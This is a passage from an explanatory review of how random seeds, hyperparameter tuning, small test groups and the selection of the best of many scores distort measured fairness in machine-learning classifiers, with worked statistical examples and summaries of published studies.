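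Methods that tie on accuracy and fairness can still differ in training time. On KDD Census, training took 6 minutes 50 seconds with DiffDP and 10 minutes 5 seconds with HSIC, a difference of many hours when tuning requires hundreds of runs.

Ganesh and colleagues also measured ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction changes between models with similar accuracy. When ambiguity is high, many people's outcomes depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

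| Dataset | Ordinary training | DiffDP | HSIC | PRemover | AdvDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Adult | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| ACS Income | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| COMPAS | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

PRemover has the lowest ambiguity of the four interventions on Bank Marketing and the highest on ACS Income, so this ranking also depends on the dataset. On COMPAS, nearly every defendant's prediction changed between some pair of models, even without an intervention.

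### How much the random seed matters

Results can differ even when every setting stays the same. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured this with a small neural network that predicted whether 195,665 Californians earned more than $50,000. They compared men and women using the absolute average odds difference. They kept the data split fixed, so all the variation came from randomness in training.

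The seed affected the network's starting weights and the order of the training records, which the program reshuffled before every epoch. The researchers trained 50 models with both varying, 50 with only the starting weights varying and 50 with only the order varying. Changing only the order produced about as wide a range of fairness scores as changing both, while changing only the starting weights produced a much narrower range.

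They also tracked fairness from epoch 100 to epoch 300. Fairness rose and fell together in runs with the same data order but different starting weights, with an average correlation of 0.94. In runs with the same starting weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The pattern was similar for two other datasets, two other fairness metrics and several batch sizes, learning rates and architectures.

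A model's fairness score depends most on the batches it was trained on most recently. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models with different training histories and trained them all for one more epoch on the same sequence of batches, and the models' fairness scores moved close together. The scores were still fluctuating in a run of 3,000 epochs, although accuracy had settled before epoch 100. A study that stops at epoch 300 could therefore report a noticeably different fairness gap from one that stops at epoch 299.

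Small groups cause much of this instability. Women earning more than $50,000 were the rarest combination of group and outcome in the data. Their predictions were almost twice as likely to change at least once during the later epochs as those for any other combination.

The order of the training data can affect fairness as much as an intervention does. The researchers rearranged the records so that the final batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women, without adding or removing any records. Training for one epoch in this order made an ordinary model about as fair as established interventions did. Using the same order with reweighing overcorrected and produced a large gap in the other direction.

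Han and colleagues show roughly how much results vary on datasets of different sizes. They repeated ordinary training ten times with new seeds and data splits, and compared men and women. The table shows averages and standard deviations in percentage points.

| Dataset | Records | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 14.5 ± 11.6 |
| Adult | 45,222 | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 14.2 ± 3.1 |
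| ACS Income | 195,665 | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 3.4 ± 0.6 |

These figures combine the effects of seed and split, so the seed alone probably accounts for less. Suppose two methods truly differ by two points in demographic parity and vary between runs as much as ordinary training does. On ACS Income, one run of each would usually show which method is better. On German, the difference between two ten-run averages would still have a standard error of about 1.9 points. All seven methods may therefore nearly tie on German only because the dataset is too small to separate them.

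Fixing the seed does not always make a result repeatable. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (Qian, Pham et al., 2021) trained image classifiers 16 times with the same data, settings, starting weights and data order. The results still differed because of the software. For example, parallel calculations can finish in a different order, which changes how numbers are rounded. For one intervention, the demographic parity difference ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. For some other methods, it varied by less than 0.1 points.

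Variation between training runs can change which method appears fairer. Qian and colleagues made 154 comparisons between an intervention and its baseline, each on one fairness metric. In 14 of them, the intervention was less fair than the baseline on average, but a researcher who trained each model once could have found it fairer. Of the 32 papers on fairness in deep learning that they surveyed, only 34.4% used multiple runs.

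It is surprising that rounding errors could matter so much if starting weights matter so little. A likely reason is that Qian and colleagues trained much deeper networks, in which tiny differences can grow more. Data order may therefore dominate only in small networks like the one in the Californian experiment.

### Hyperparameters on slightly different datasets

If some hyperparameter values were fair on every dataset, analysts could adopt them. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, looked for such values by changing the data slightly. They used six datasets of 297 to 48,842 records and measured fairness by the gap in true positive rates.

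The researchers first derived a causal graph from each dataset, with arrows showing which attributes influence which. An arrow's direction is often unclear from the data alone. In Adult, for example, gender might influence occupation, or occupation might influence the gender recorded in the survey. The researchers then generated artificial datasets from graphs that fit the original data equally well and rejected records that looked too unlike the real ones. They call the resulting datasets neighbours.

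For logistic regression, Monjezi and colleagues ran an automated search over hyperparameters and ranked them by their influence on the fairness gap. On two neighbours of Adult whose graphs differed by one arrow, the lists of the four most influential hyperparameters did not overlap. Whether to include an intercept (a constant term) was in the top four for five of the six datasets under one graph, but for only one under the alternative graph. They conclude that there is no evidence that any hyperparameter choice is universally fair or unfair. They write in the introduction that logistic regression's hyperparameters remain robust, but their detailed results do not support this.

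The rankings order the hyperparameters by importance but don't show how large their effects were. If all the effects were small, chance could easily reorder them. The results for a dataset of student grades suggest that this happened. Its two causal graphs had identical arrows and differed only in the estimated strengths of the influences, yet their lists of the most important hyperparameters had only one in common. The study is therefore good evidence that no single tuning recipe suits every dataset, but weak evidence that causal structure determines which settings matter.

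The same study tested two post-processing methods on 15 combinations of model type and dataset. Threshold Optimizer, which implements the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, had a robust effect on fairness in 5 of them. Calibrated Equalized Odds, which also tries to keep predicted scores meaningful as probabilities, had a robust effect in 2. With logistic regression, Threshold Optimizer widened the gap in true positive rates by 27 percentage points on one neighbour of Adult and narrowed it by 10 on another. On the student data, it changed the gap by at most 3 points for every model type.

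These are worst-case results, because the search is designed to find datasets on which a practice fails. Success in 5 of 15 cases does not mean that Threshold Optimizer would fail on two-thirds of ordinary new datasets. In another of the study's experiments, keeping only the highest-ranked attributes did not change the gap on the original Adult data, but widened it by 23 points on one generated neighbour.

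### Twenty-five settings with little effect

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, found much less sensitivity. They studied synthetic data with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect what is released. They trained three types of classifier on this data, applied eight fairness interventions and tested the models on real records, using 20 random seeds.

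Two post-processing methods did best: Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds correction, and a method that reverses decisions close to the threshold to help the disadvantaged group. On a score combining accuracy or F1 with a fairness gap, the better of the two beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of comparisons and the best in-processing method in 79.2%.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi tried 25 settings for each of two in-processing methods to check whether in-processing had lost because of its default settings. Exponentiated gradient reduction repeatedly retrains a classifier and adjusts the penalties for unfairness. They varied its maximum number of rounds from 50 to 150 and its threshold for stopping early. Grid search reduction trains models with many different penalties and picks one. They varied the number and range of the penalties. The results changed only slightly, and post-processing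 kept its lead.

### What could reconcile these results

The choice of settings probably explains much of the disagreement. Angelozzi and Arcolezi mostly varied settings that control how thoroughly a method searches for a solution. If 50 rounds already come close to the best solution, 100 more will change little. They did not vary the fairness constraint or the permitted violation, which affect the final gap more directly, and they mostly left the classifiers at their default settings. By contrast, Ganesh and colleagues tried a 32-fold range of batch sizes and a 100-fold range of learning rates on Adult, including a combination at which most of the better methods failed to train.

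Dataset size is another part of the explanation, but not all of it. Small samples make fairness scores and hyperparameter rankings less stable, and the causal study includes datasets with only 297 and 1,044 records, while the smallest in the privacy benchmark has 5,050. But HSIC also lost its lead on Adult, a large dataset on which the 25 settings made little difference.

The two 2026 studies also address different questions about post-processing. Angelozzi and Arcolezi ask which type of intervention usually does best, while Monjezi and colleagues ask whether a slightly different dataset can reverse a method's benefit. A method that usually does best can still fail on some datasets, and even the best post-processing methods lost more than a quarter of their comparisons with pre-processing. The studies largely agree on Calibrated Equalized Odds, since its results in the privacy benchmark also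 varied with the dataset and the metric. Neither study shows whether post-processing would keep its lead across the wider range of batch sizes and learning rates that Ganesh and colleagues tested, because they tested that range only for in-processing methods.

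## Why the best of many fairness scores overstates fairness

A fairness score measured on a few hundred people depends partly on luck. An analyst who measures many configurations and keeps the one with the smallest fairness gap will tend to pick a lucky one, and its gap will usually be larger on new data. The size of the increase depends on how noisy each score is, how many configurations were measured and how much they really differ.

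### Sampling noise in a measured gap

Suppose a model would approve a share p of everyone in a group if the bank could test it on the whole population. The test data contain only n members of the group. Each decision is a yes-or-no draw with variance p(1 − p), so the measured selection rate varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. When the two groups are sampled independently, their variances add up:

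measured gap = true gap + noise

standard error of the gap = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

The smaller group usually contributes most of this sum. The loan model from the first section approved 56% of 800 people in group A and 37% of 200 in group B. The two terms are 0.00031 and 0.00117, so the standard error is 0.038 and group B accounts for 79% of the variance. Testing ten times as many people from group A would lower the standard error only to 0.035, while testing ten times as many from group B would lower it to 0.021.

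Metrics that depend on outcomes are noisier still, because they use only part of each group. The loan model's true positive rates come from 480 repayers in A and 80 in B, and the gap of 0.10 between the two rates has a standard error of 0.054. The model's accuracy uses all 1,000 borrowers and has a standard error of only 0.013, so a test set large enough to compare accuracy may be far too small to compare fairness.

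### The smallest of 50 gaps

Take two groups of 200 with true selection rates of 0.35 and 0.25. The true gap is 0.10, and its standard error is

√(0.35 × 0.65/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/200) = √0.002075 ≈ 0.046

Suppose an analyst has 50 equally fair configurations, all with these true rates. She measures each one with independent noise and keeps the one with the smallest absolute gap. If the noise is roughly normal, a single configuration has a 1.6% chance of showing a gap below 0.01. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − 0.984⁵⁰, or about 55%. The smallest gap will therefore typically be about 0.01. The chosen configuration will still have a gap of about 0.10 on new people, so the selection bias from tuning is about 0.09.

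Far fewer configurations are enough to cause a large bias:

| Configurations tried | Typical smallest gap | Average gap on new data | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Picking the best score also inflates the disparate impact ratio. The true ratio is 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71, but a winner with a gap of 0.01 would have measured rates of roughly 0.30 and 0.29, giving a ratio of about 0.97.

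For a score without a floor at zero, the best score among K equally good candidates exceeds their true value by an average of about σ√(2 ln K), where σ is the standard error. This common approximation grows slowly with K and is somewhat too high when K is small. For 50 candidates it gives 2.8 standard errors, while the exact average for normal noise is 2.25.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) lists hyperparameter choice among its examples and says the bias is especially large when many candidates are closely matched. The 50 configurations above are exactly tied, so they are close to a worst case.

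### Why a shared test set reduces the bias

The example assumed independent noise, as if the analyst had tested each configuration on different people, but in practice she scores them all on the same people. If the test set happens to include unusually creditworthy members of group B, the gap shrinks for every configuration, and none gains an advantage. Only people on whom the configurations disagree can affect which one scores best.

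Suppose any two configurations disagree on 10% of the people in each group, equally often in each direction. The difference between their measured gaps then has a variance of 2 × 0.10/200 = 0.001. With separate test sets, the variance would be 2 × 0.002075 = 0.00415. The part of the noise that differs between configurations has a standard deviation of √(0.001/2) ≈ 0.022, about half the original 0.046. Choosing the best of 50 configurations lowers the measured gap by about 2.25 times this, or 0.05, so the smallest gap will typically be about 0.05 instead of 0.01. The shared part of the noise still makes the result uncertain, but it is as likely to raise the gap as to lower it.

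Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this effect for accuracy. They found that Orcetra, their automatic model-search program, scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score. It tried about 40 candidates per dataset, and the median test set had 6,000 records. The approximation above, with the ordinary standard error, predicted an inflation of 1.3 percentage points, but the measured inflation was 0.27 points, about a fifth of that.

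Zhang and Zhao attribute the difference to shared noise cancelling. Real differences in quality probably contributed too, since the approximation assumes equally good candidates but Orcetra searched several model families. How well the result applies to fairness depends on how often configurations disagree about members of the smaller group. Less noise may cancel on COMPAS, given the very high ambiguity Ganesh and colleagues measured there.

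### When some configurations really are fairer

Tuning would be pointless if all configurations were equally fair. Suppose instead that their true gaps follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and that each measurement adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. A configuration with an unusually small measured gap is then probably both fairer than average and lucky. Its expected true improvement over the average configuration is

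expected true gain = observed gain × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction is the share of the variance in measured gaps that is real. If the average gap is 0.10 and the winner's is 0.01, the observed gain is 0.09. How much of it will survive on new data depends on the spread of the true gaps and the size of the groups:

| Standard deviation of true gaps (τ) | People per group | Share of variance that is real | Winner's expected true gap |
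|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 200 | 30% | 0.07 |
| 0.06 | 200 | 63% | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 2,000 | 81% | 0.03 |

In every row except the top one, choosing the configuration with the smallest measured gap was worthwhile, because it is expected to be fairer than the average configuration. But its true gap is still several times the 0.01 that the analyst measured.

An analyst can estimate from her own results how much of the variance in measured gaps is real. If the 50 measured gaps have a standard deviation of 0.055, their variance is 0.0030. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.0021 leaves 0.0009, so about 30% is real. If the configurations share a test set, she subtracts only the part of the noise that differs between them. The calculation requires signed gaps, and it is only approximate when the true gaps are far from normally distributed, for example when a few interventions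 are much stronger than the rest.

Real differences between configurations also limit the harm from choosing on the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks. In each run they drew 30 configurations at random, picked one by its validation accuracy and one by its test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, choosing on the test set gained nothing in 48.3% of runs, almost always because both methods picked the same configuration. The average gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points, depending on the model. On MRPC, a much smaller dataset of paraphrased sentences, only 12.9% of runs showed no gain, and the average gain was between 0.99 and 1.58 points.

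Tuning all the models on the test set hardly changed their ranking. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should be able to admit and defend the practice. That conclusion is harder to apply to fairness, because for the bank's 1,000 borrowers, the gap in true positive rates is about four times as noisy as accuracy. The same search could therefore overstate fairness far more than accuracy.

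### Noise makes a single absolute gap too large

When nobody picks the best of several scores, noise has the opposite effect and makes a perfectly equal model appear slightly unfair on a typical test set. Suppose a model has a true selection rate of 0.30 in each of two groups of 200. The measured difference between the groups averages 0 because positive and negative errors cancel, but its absolute value averages about 0.8 times the standard error, or 0.037.

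The effect is larger when groups are small. The 15% test set from German Credit described earlier would contain about 16 good credit risks aged 25 or under and 89 older ones. If a model had a true positive rate of 70% in both age groups, the measured absolute gap would still average about 10 percentage points. Noise also inflates metrics that take a maximum, such as equalized odds difference. This metric would average about 0.05 for a model with no true gap in either error rate but as much noise as the bank's loan model.

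Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied summaries of performance across many groups, including the difference between the best and the worst group. Using Jensen's inequality, they show that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average, so noise can only push such a summary upwards. In their simulations, every common summary they tried overstated the true disparity. For the variance between groups, they derive the exact bias:

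expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people and a model that is 80% accurate in all of them. The true variance in accuracy across groups is 0, but an analyst would measure 0.0032 on average, because that is the squared standard error of each group's accuracy (0.8 × 0.2/50). The highest and lowest measured accuracies would differ by about 28 percentage points, by the usual formula for the range of 100 normal draws.

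Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects the variance but not the bootstrap confidence intervals, because the bootstrap adds more noise by redrawing the test records many times to see how much a result varies. In the simulation above, the usual 95% intervals never contained the true value of 0. After Lum and colleagues corrected for both sources of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

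They also applied this method to a model trained on Adult. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups. After the correction, both intervals included 0. The smallest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

The upward bias makes validation and test results harder to compare. If an analyst picks the best of 50 perfectly fair configurations, its validation gap will be close to 0, while its gap on a test set of the same size will average 0.037. The chosen model is still perfectly fair, though the increase might look like a loss of fairness. Keeping the sign of the gap avoids this problem because the test gap then averages 0 over repeated samples.

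### Which reported scores are biased

What matters is whether the score that decided the choice is also the score in the report. With the 50 equally unfair configurations and independent noise, the results would be:

| Data used to choose | Score in the report | Typical reported gap | Biased by the selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | The winner's test score | 0.01 | Yes |
| Validation set | The winner's validation score | 0.01 | Yes |
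| Validation set | The winner's score on an unused test set | 0.10 | No |

Choosing a model on the test set and reporting the chosen model's validation score are statistically the same mistake, because in both cases the analyst reports the score she used to make the choice. A larger validation set or cross-validation reduces the resulting bias by reducing noise in the scores, but does not remove it.

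The score from an unused test set is an unbiased measure of the chosen configuration, even if the choice was poor, provided that the metric keeps the sign of the gap. The score is no longer unbiased if the analyst changes the settings after seeing it.

Tuning hyperparameters in a preliminary study can also bias an evaluation. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, examined the practice of tuning once on all the data, fixing the hyperparameters and then running cross-validation. Each fold's test records have already influenced the hyperparameters, although the model has not been trained on them. Compared with tuning afresh inside each fold, this practice made the error rate of a classifier with only two hyperparameters look lower on all 13 datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, the error was 26.3% instead of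 27.5%, a bigger difference than Cawley and Talbot found between competing classifiers under a fair protocol.

Repeated checks also weaken statistical guarantees of fairness. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unfair configuration 5% of the time. If an analyst applies it independently to 50 unfair configurations, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. Because a hyperparameter search evaluates the demographic parity gap many times on the same data, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses additional datasets for tuning, then applies the chosen hyperparameters to different training sets of the same size.

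### When tuning picks a worse configuration

A biased score does not always lead to a bad choice. When all 50 configurations are equally unfair, the reported gap is wrong by 0.09, but no other configuration would have been fairer. In other cases, selecting by a noisy score leads the analyst to choose a worse configuration over a better one.

Cawley and Talbot showed this on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 records each. They adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to lower the cross-validation error, which on average fell throughout the search. The true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the hyperparameters began to fit chance features of each sample.

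More hyperparameters give a search more room to overfit the tuning score. Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier on the German data, once with a single scale parameter for all attributes and once with a separate one for each of the 20 attributes. The more flexible version got a better tuning score (222 against 228, where lower is better) but a worse error rate on test data (25.8% against 23.5%).

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) separates the two problems. Meta-overfitting is the difference between the selected configuration's true error and its validation error, which corresponds to the selection bias from tuning. Overtuning is the difference between the selected configuration's true error and the lowest true error of any configuration that had the lowest validation error at some point in the search so far.

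Suppose the configuration with the smallest validation fairness gap found so far has a validation gap of 0.05 and a true gap of 0.06. The search then replaces it with one that has a validation gap of 0.01 and a true gap of 0.10. Meta-overfitting here is the difference between the new configuration's true and validation gaps, 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Overtuning is the increase in the true gap from the old configuration to the new one, 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04.

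Schneider and colleagues reanalysed tuning runs from seven published collections, leaving out runs in which tuning had barely improved the test score at any point. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, overtuning was so severe that the chosen configuration was worse than the default or the first one tried.

In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs with 500 configurations each, Schneider and colleagues estimated that using 5,000 records instead of 500 reduced meta-overfitting by 0.026, on metrics such as accuracy that mostly range from 0 to 1. Replacing a single validation set with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation reduced it by 0.028. Both changes also made overtuning less likely. The runs tuned predictive performance, so these amounts may not hold for fairness gaps, but reducing noise should help with those too.

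They regard meta-overfitting as the less important problem because tuning only has to rank the configurations correctly. That is reasonable for a bank that wants the best available model, but less so for a study whose main result is the size of a fairness gap, since the ranking can be right while the reported gap is far too small.

*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that the effects of overtuning may become visible only after many configurations have been tried, but the bias in the winning score can appear much sooner, as in the example with five configurations.

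### Overfitting fairness during training

Training alone can also make a model's fairness gap smaller on its training data than on new data. An in-processing penalty, for example, reduces the gap on the training records, and some of that reduction may depend on features of those particular records. If a typical configuration has a larger gap on the validation set than on the training set, training is the likely cause. A further increase in the selected configuration's gap from the validation set to the test set suggests an effect of selection.

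Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, derive upper limits on the increase from training to new data. They define the fairness generalization error as the expected absolute gap on a new sample minus the gap on the training data. For demographic parity with n training records, one of their bounds is approximately

increase ≤ √[ (n/2) × (1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))² × I ]

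Here, I is the mutual information between the model and the training records' attributes and group memberships. It measures how much the model reveals about the specific people in its training data. If the model reveals nothing about them, the bound is 0. The full version of the bound averages over the group sizes that could occur by chance.

The bracketed term with the group sizes resembles the standard error of a gap and is smallest when the groups are the same size. With 1,000 training records and the same I, a 900 to 100 split makes the bound 2.7 times as large as an even split does. The bound for equalized odds depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome, which in the bank's data would be the 80 repayers in group B.

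The same mathematics applies to tuning if the validation set replaces the training data. Choosing among 50 already trained models can reveal at most ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats of information about the validation set. For two groups of 200, the bound on the bias is then roughly 0.28. The bias in the worked example was 0.05 to 0.09, so the bound is correct but too loose to help an analyst adjust her result.

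Laakom and colleagues also derive tighter bounds based on the model's losses and compare them with measurements on COMPAS and Adult. Each measured point combines 1,050 training runs, with 21 random samples of records each split 50 times at random into training and test halves. On COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute, ordinary training and all three demographic parity interventions had larger gaps on new data than on the training data. The increase was greatest with few records. Some interventions made the increase slightly smaller than under ordinary training, while others made it larger and sometimes doubled it. An intervention's gap on the training data is therefore a poor guide to how it compares with an ordinary model on new people.

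Because group balance matters in the bounds, Laakom and colleagues tried filling half of each training batch with men and half with women. The table shows the resulting demographic parity differences on COMPAS test data, in percentage points:

| Method | 250 records, ordinary batches | 250 records, balanced batches | 2,500 records, ordinary batches | 2,500 records, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
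| DiffDP | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| PRemover | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Balancing reduced the gap in every case, but by widely varying amounts. Laakom and colleagues summarize these results as a tenfold reduction, which HSIC reached with 2,500 records, but PRemover's gap fell by only 7%. Balancing also helped DiffDP and HSIC far more with 2,500 records than with 250, although the bounds suggest that overfitting should matter most in small samples.

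These are gaps on test data, not increases from training to test data, so they support the theory only indirectly. Balancing also raises the number of women in a batch of 32 from about six to 16, which makes the fairness penalty less noisy. This may help training reduce the true gap more effectively even if overfitting stays the same.

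## What happens when tuned fairness is measured on new data

If selection inflates fairness scores, the scores should get worse when researchers measure the same methods on people whose data wasn't used to choose the settings. The easiest way to get such data is to split an existing dataset again.

### Ten new splits of five datasets

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared interventions on five datasets. The smallest, Ricci, covers 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam, and the largest, a version of Adult, covers about 30,000 people. The study randomly split each dataset ten times, using two-thirds of the records for training and the rest for testing.

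Fairness scores varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues thought the interventions might be more brittle than researchers had assumed. But a new split changes both the training data, which may make the model less fair, and the test data, which may give an equally fair model a worse score. On Ricci, the test set, a third of the data, contains only 39 firefighters, so chance alone will change any fairness metric substantially.

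Friedler and colleagues also tuned the strength of a pre-processing method that edits attributes until their distributions match across groups. They tuned it once for accuracy and once for the disparate impact ratio, which they also reported. Reporting a different fairness metric would have given limited protection, because they found that many of these metrics rise and fall together, so a model that looks unusually fair by one metric on a test set will often look fair by the others too.

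### Errors in the benchmark's code

Schelter and colleagues found other flaws in the benchmark's code besides the choice of hyperparameters on the test set. Friedler and colleagues had tuned the fairness interventions but left the underlying classifiers at their default settings. The code dropped records with missing values, did not put numerical attributes on a common scale and did not fix the random seeds for the splits. Schelter and colleagues therefore could not reproduce the original results exactly, though their own runs with default settings varied by a similar amount.

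Choosing settings on the test set inflates scores, but it is an unlikely cause of the large variation between splits. If the noise is independent and normal, the best of ten scores has a standard deviation about 0.6 times that of a single score. The untuned classifiers are a more plausible cause, because small changes in the training data may greatly change a poorly fitted model.

Unscaled attributes may also have contributed. In 216 runs on Ricci, Schelter and colleagues compared models with and without scaling. Decision trees did equally well either way, but logistic regression without scaling often got fewer than half of its predictions right.

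### Does tuning remove the variation?

Schelter and colleagues tested the effect of tuning on the German Credit dataset, using 70% of records for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained logistic regression and decision trees, once with default settings and once with settings chosen by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. The grid search covered 12 combinations of settings for logistic regression and 72 for decision trees. They combined these models with three pre-processing variants and two post-processing methods, and repeated everything with 16 random seeds, for a total of 1,344 runs.

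In many cases, the tuned models were more accurate and their fairness scores varied less. The abstract says the high variability in earlier studies is "often an artifact" of missing tuning, but the results section says only that it might be one.

The more careful version fits the evidence better. Schelter and colleagues show their results as scatter plots and do not calculate how much of the variation tuning removed. They tested both pre-processing and post-processing, but all the examples they list involve pre-processing. They compared tuned with untuned classifiers, so their experiment does not show how much the other error, choosing on the test set, had inflated the benchmark's scores.

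The dataset is also too small to give stable fairness scores, however well the models are tuned. The test set has 200 people. Suppose 60 of them belong to the smaller group and a model approves 80% of each group. The disparate impact ratio then has a standard error of about 0.08, so a model that is equally likely to approve people from either group will often score 0.92 or 1.08. Tuning can reduce this noise only by changing how many people the model approves. If the tuned model approved 95% of each group, the standard error would fall to about 0.035. Some of the extra stability could therefore come from models that approve nearly everybody. The plots of accuracy and fairness are not enough to rule this out.

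Another problem is that Schelter and colleagues compared men and women using the German Credit data, which do not reliably distinguish the two, as Fabris and colleagues explained.

Larger datasets give steadier results. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) reports low variance across splits for fair classifiers on Adult. This agrees with repeated runs by Han and colleagues, in which the demographic parity difference varied about six times as much on the smaller German Credit dataset as on Adult. Dataset size probably explains much of the instability that Friedler and colleagues found, and the lack of tuning probably added to it.

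Using a large dataset does not remove every source of instability. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) ranked models on the Bank Marketing dataset after preparing the data in different ways. Rankings by F1, a measure of predictive performance, had an average correlation of 0.747 between preparations. For rankings by equalized odds, the correlation was 0.04, so a model's fairness rank in one version of the dataset was almost no help in predicting its rank in another. The interventions from the benchmark by Friedler and colleagues were similarly unstable.

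### The least fair model on its best day

An analyst who can choose the split can exploit this instability. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use "d-hacking" to mean choosing a model because it looks fair on one particular sample, whether deliberately or by accident. They took the name from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

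Black and colleagues used 2,754 mortgage applications from the Boston area (the HMDA dataset) and the 1,000 customers in German Credit. They trained four types of model with Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, to reduce the demographic parity difference between men and women. For each model, Fairlearn searched a grid of ten penalty strengths. They repeated this on ten random splits, with 80% of records for training and 20% for testing.

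On both datasets, logistic regression had the largest average gap. The researchers then looked at the split on which it did best. The table shows demographic parity differences on the test set, in percentage points.

| Model | Mortgages, average of ten splits | Mortgages, selected split | German Credit, average of ten splits | German Credit, selected split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 | 8.92 | 6.27 |
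| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 | 9.22 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 | 8.59 | 3.59 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 | 8.13 | 5.01 |

The model with the largest average gap appears to be the fairest of the four on the selected splits. On the mortgage data, logistic regression's accuracy was 92.56% on the selected split and 92.27% on average, so accuracy did not indicate that the fairness result was misleading. On German Credit, its accuracy was 69.50% on the selected split and 73.05% on average.

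The mortgage result is much stronger evidence than the German Credit result. On German Credit, the four averages are within 1.1 points of each other, so logistic regression is barely worse than the rest. If four models are equally fair, each has about a 94% chance of coming first on at least one of ten splits. A perfectly fair model with the group sizes and approval rates assumed above would have an average measured gap of about 5 points, so noise may explain much of all four averages.

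On the mortgage data, the average gap for logistic regression was about twice that of the other models, but the smallest of its ten measured gaps was only 6.74 points, so that split alone would not have revealed the problem. If a fifth of the 551 test applicants are women, and the model approves 70% of women and 90% of men, the measured gap has a standard error of 4.6 points and the smallest of ten would typically be about 13 points. The observed minimum is much lower, which suggests that the models trained on different splits differed in fairness and that the variation was not just sampling noise in the test set.

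The problem also occurred with more complex models. Black and colleagues trained four neural networks on the mortgage data, and the one with the largest average gap, 10.78 points, had the smallest gap of the four on one split, 0.69 points. They also used five splits of German Credit to test a training method designed to protect subgroups such as Black women. Logistic regression again had the largest average gap, 9.85 points, but the smallest gap on the first split, 0.85 points.

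These experiments show what an analyst could report after seeing ten results. They do not test the usual practice of tuning on a validation set, which should produce less inflation.

### Testing in another place

New splits come from the same population, but a bank may train a model in one region and use it in another. Black and colleagues trained models on mortgage data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and tested them on data from a more rural part of the area. They also trained models on income data from California and tested them on data from Tennessee. The table again shows demographic parity differences in percentage points.

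| Model | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.81 | 12.07 | 7.83 | 10.22 |
| Logistic regression | 8.69 | 30.63 | 3.52 | 9.66 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 5.94 | 8.81 | 12.74 |
| Support vector machine | 1.12 | 2.68 | 3.26 | 11.48 |

All eight fairness gaps were larger in the new location. Accuracy was a poor guide to these increases because it rose for every model in the rural area and fell for every model in Tennessee. An analyst who chose the fairest model on Californian data would have picked the support vector machine, which ranked third for fairness in Tennessee.

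Each figure comes from a single split, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The increases also reflect both overfitting and real differences between the two populations. Choosing settings in California without overfitting would not have prevented the part caused by population differences. In a larger study, Ding and colleagues adjusted models to satisfy demographic parity in one US state and tested them in the others. Neither accuracy nor fairness followed a predictable pattern there either.

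### When the validation data do not resemble the test data

Even a separate validation set can lead to a bad choice of hyperparameters if its mix of people differs from the mix that matters. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested this with methods that discourage image classifiers from relying on misleading correlations. One task was identifying blond hair in the CelebA dataset of celebrity photos. Blond men make up 0.86% of the training images, so a model can do well by associating blond hair with women.

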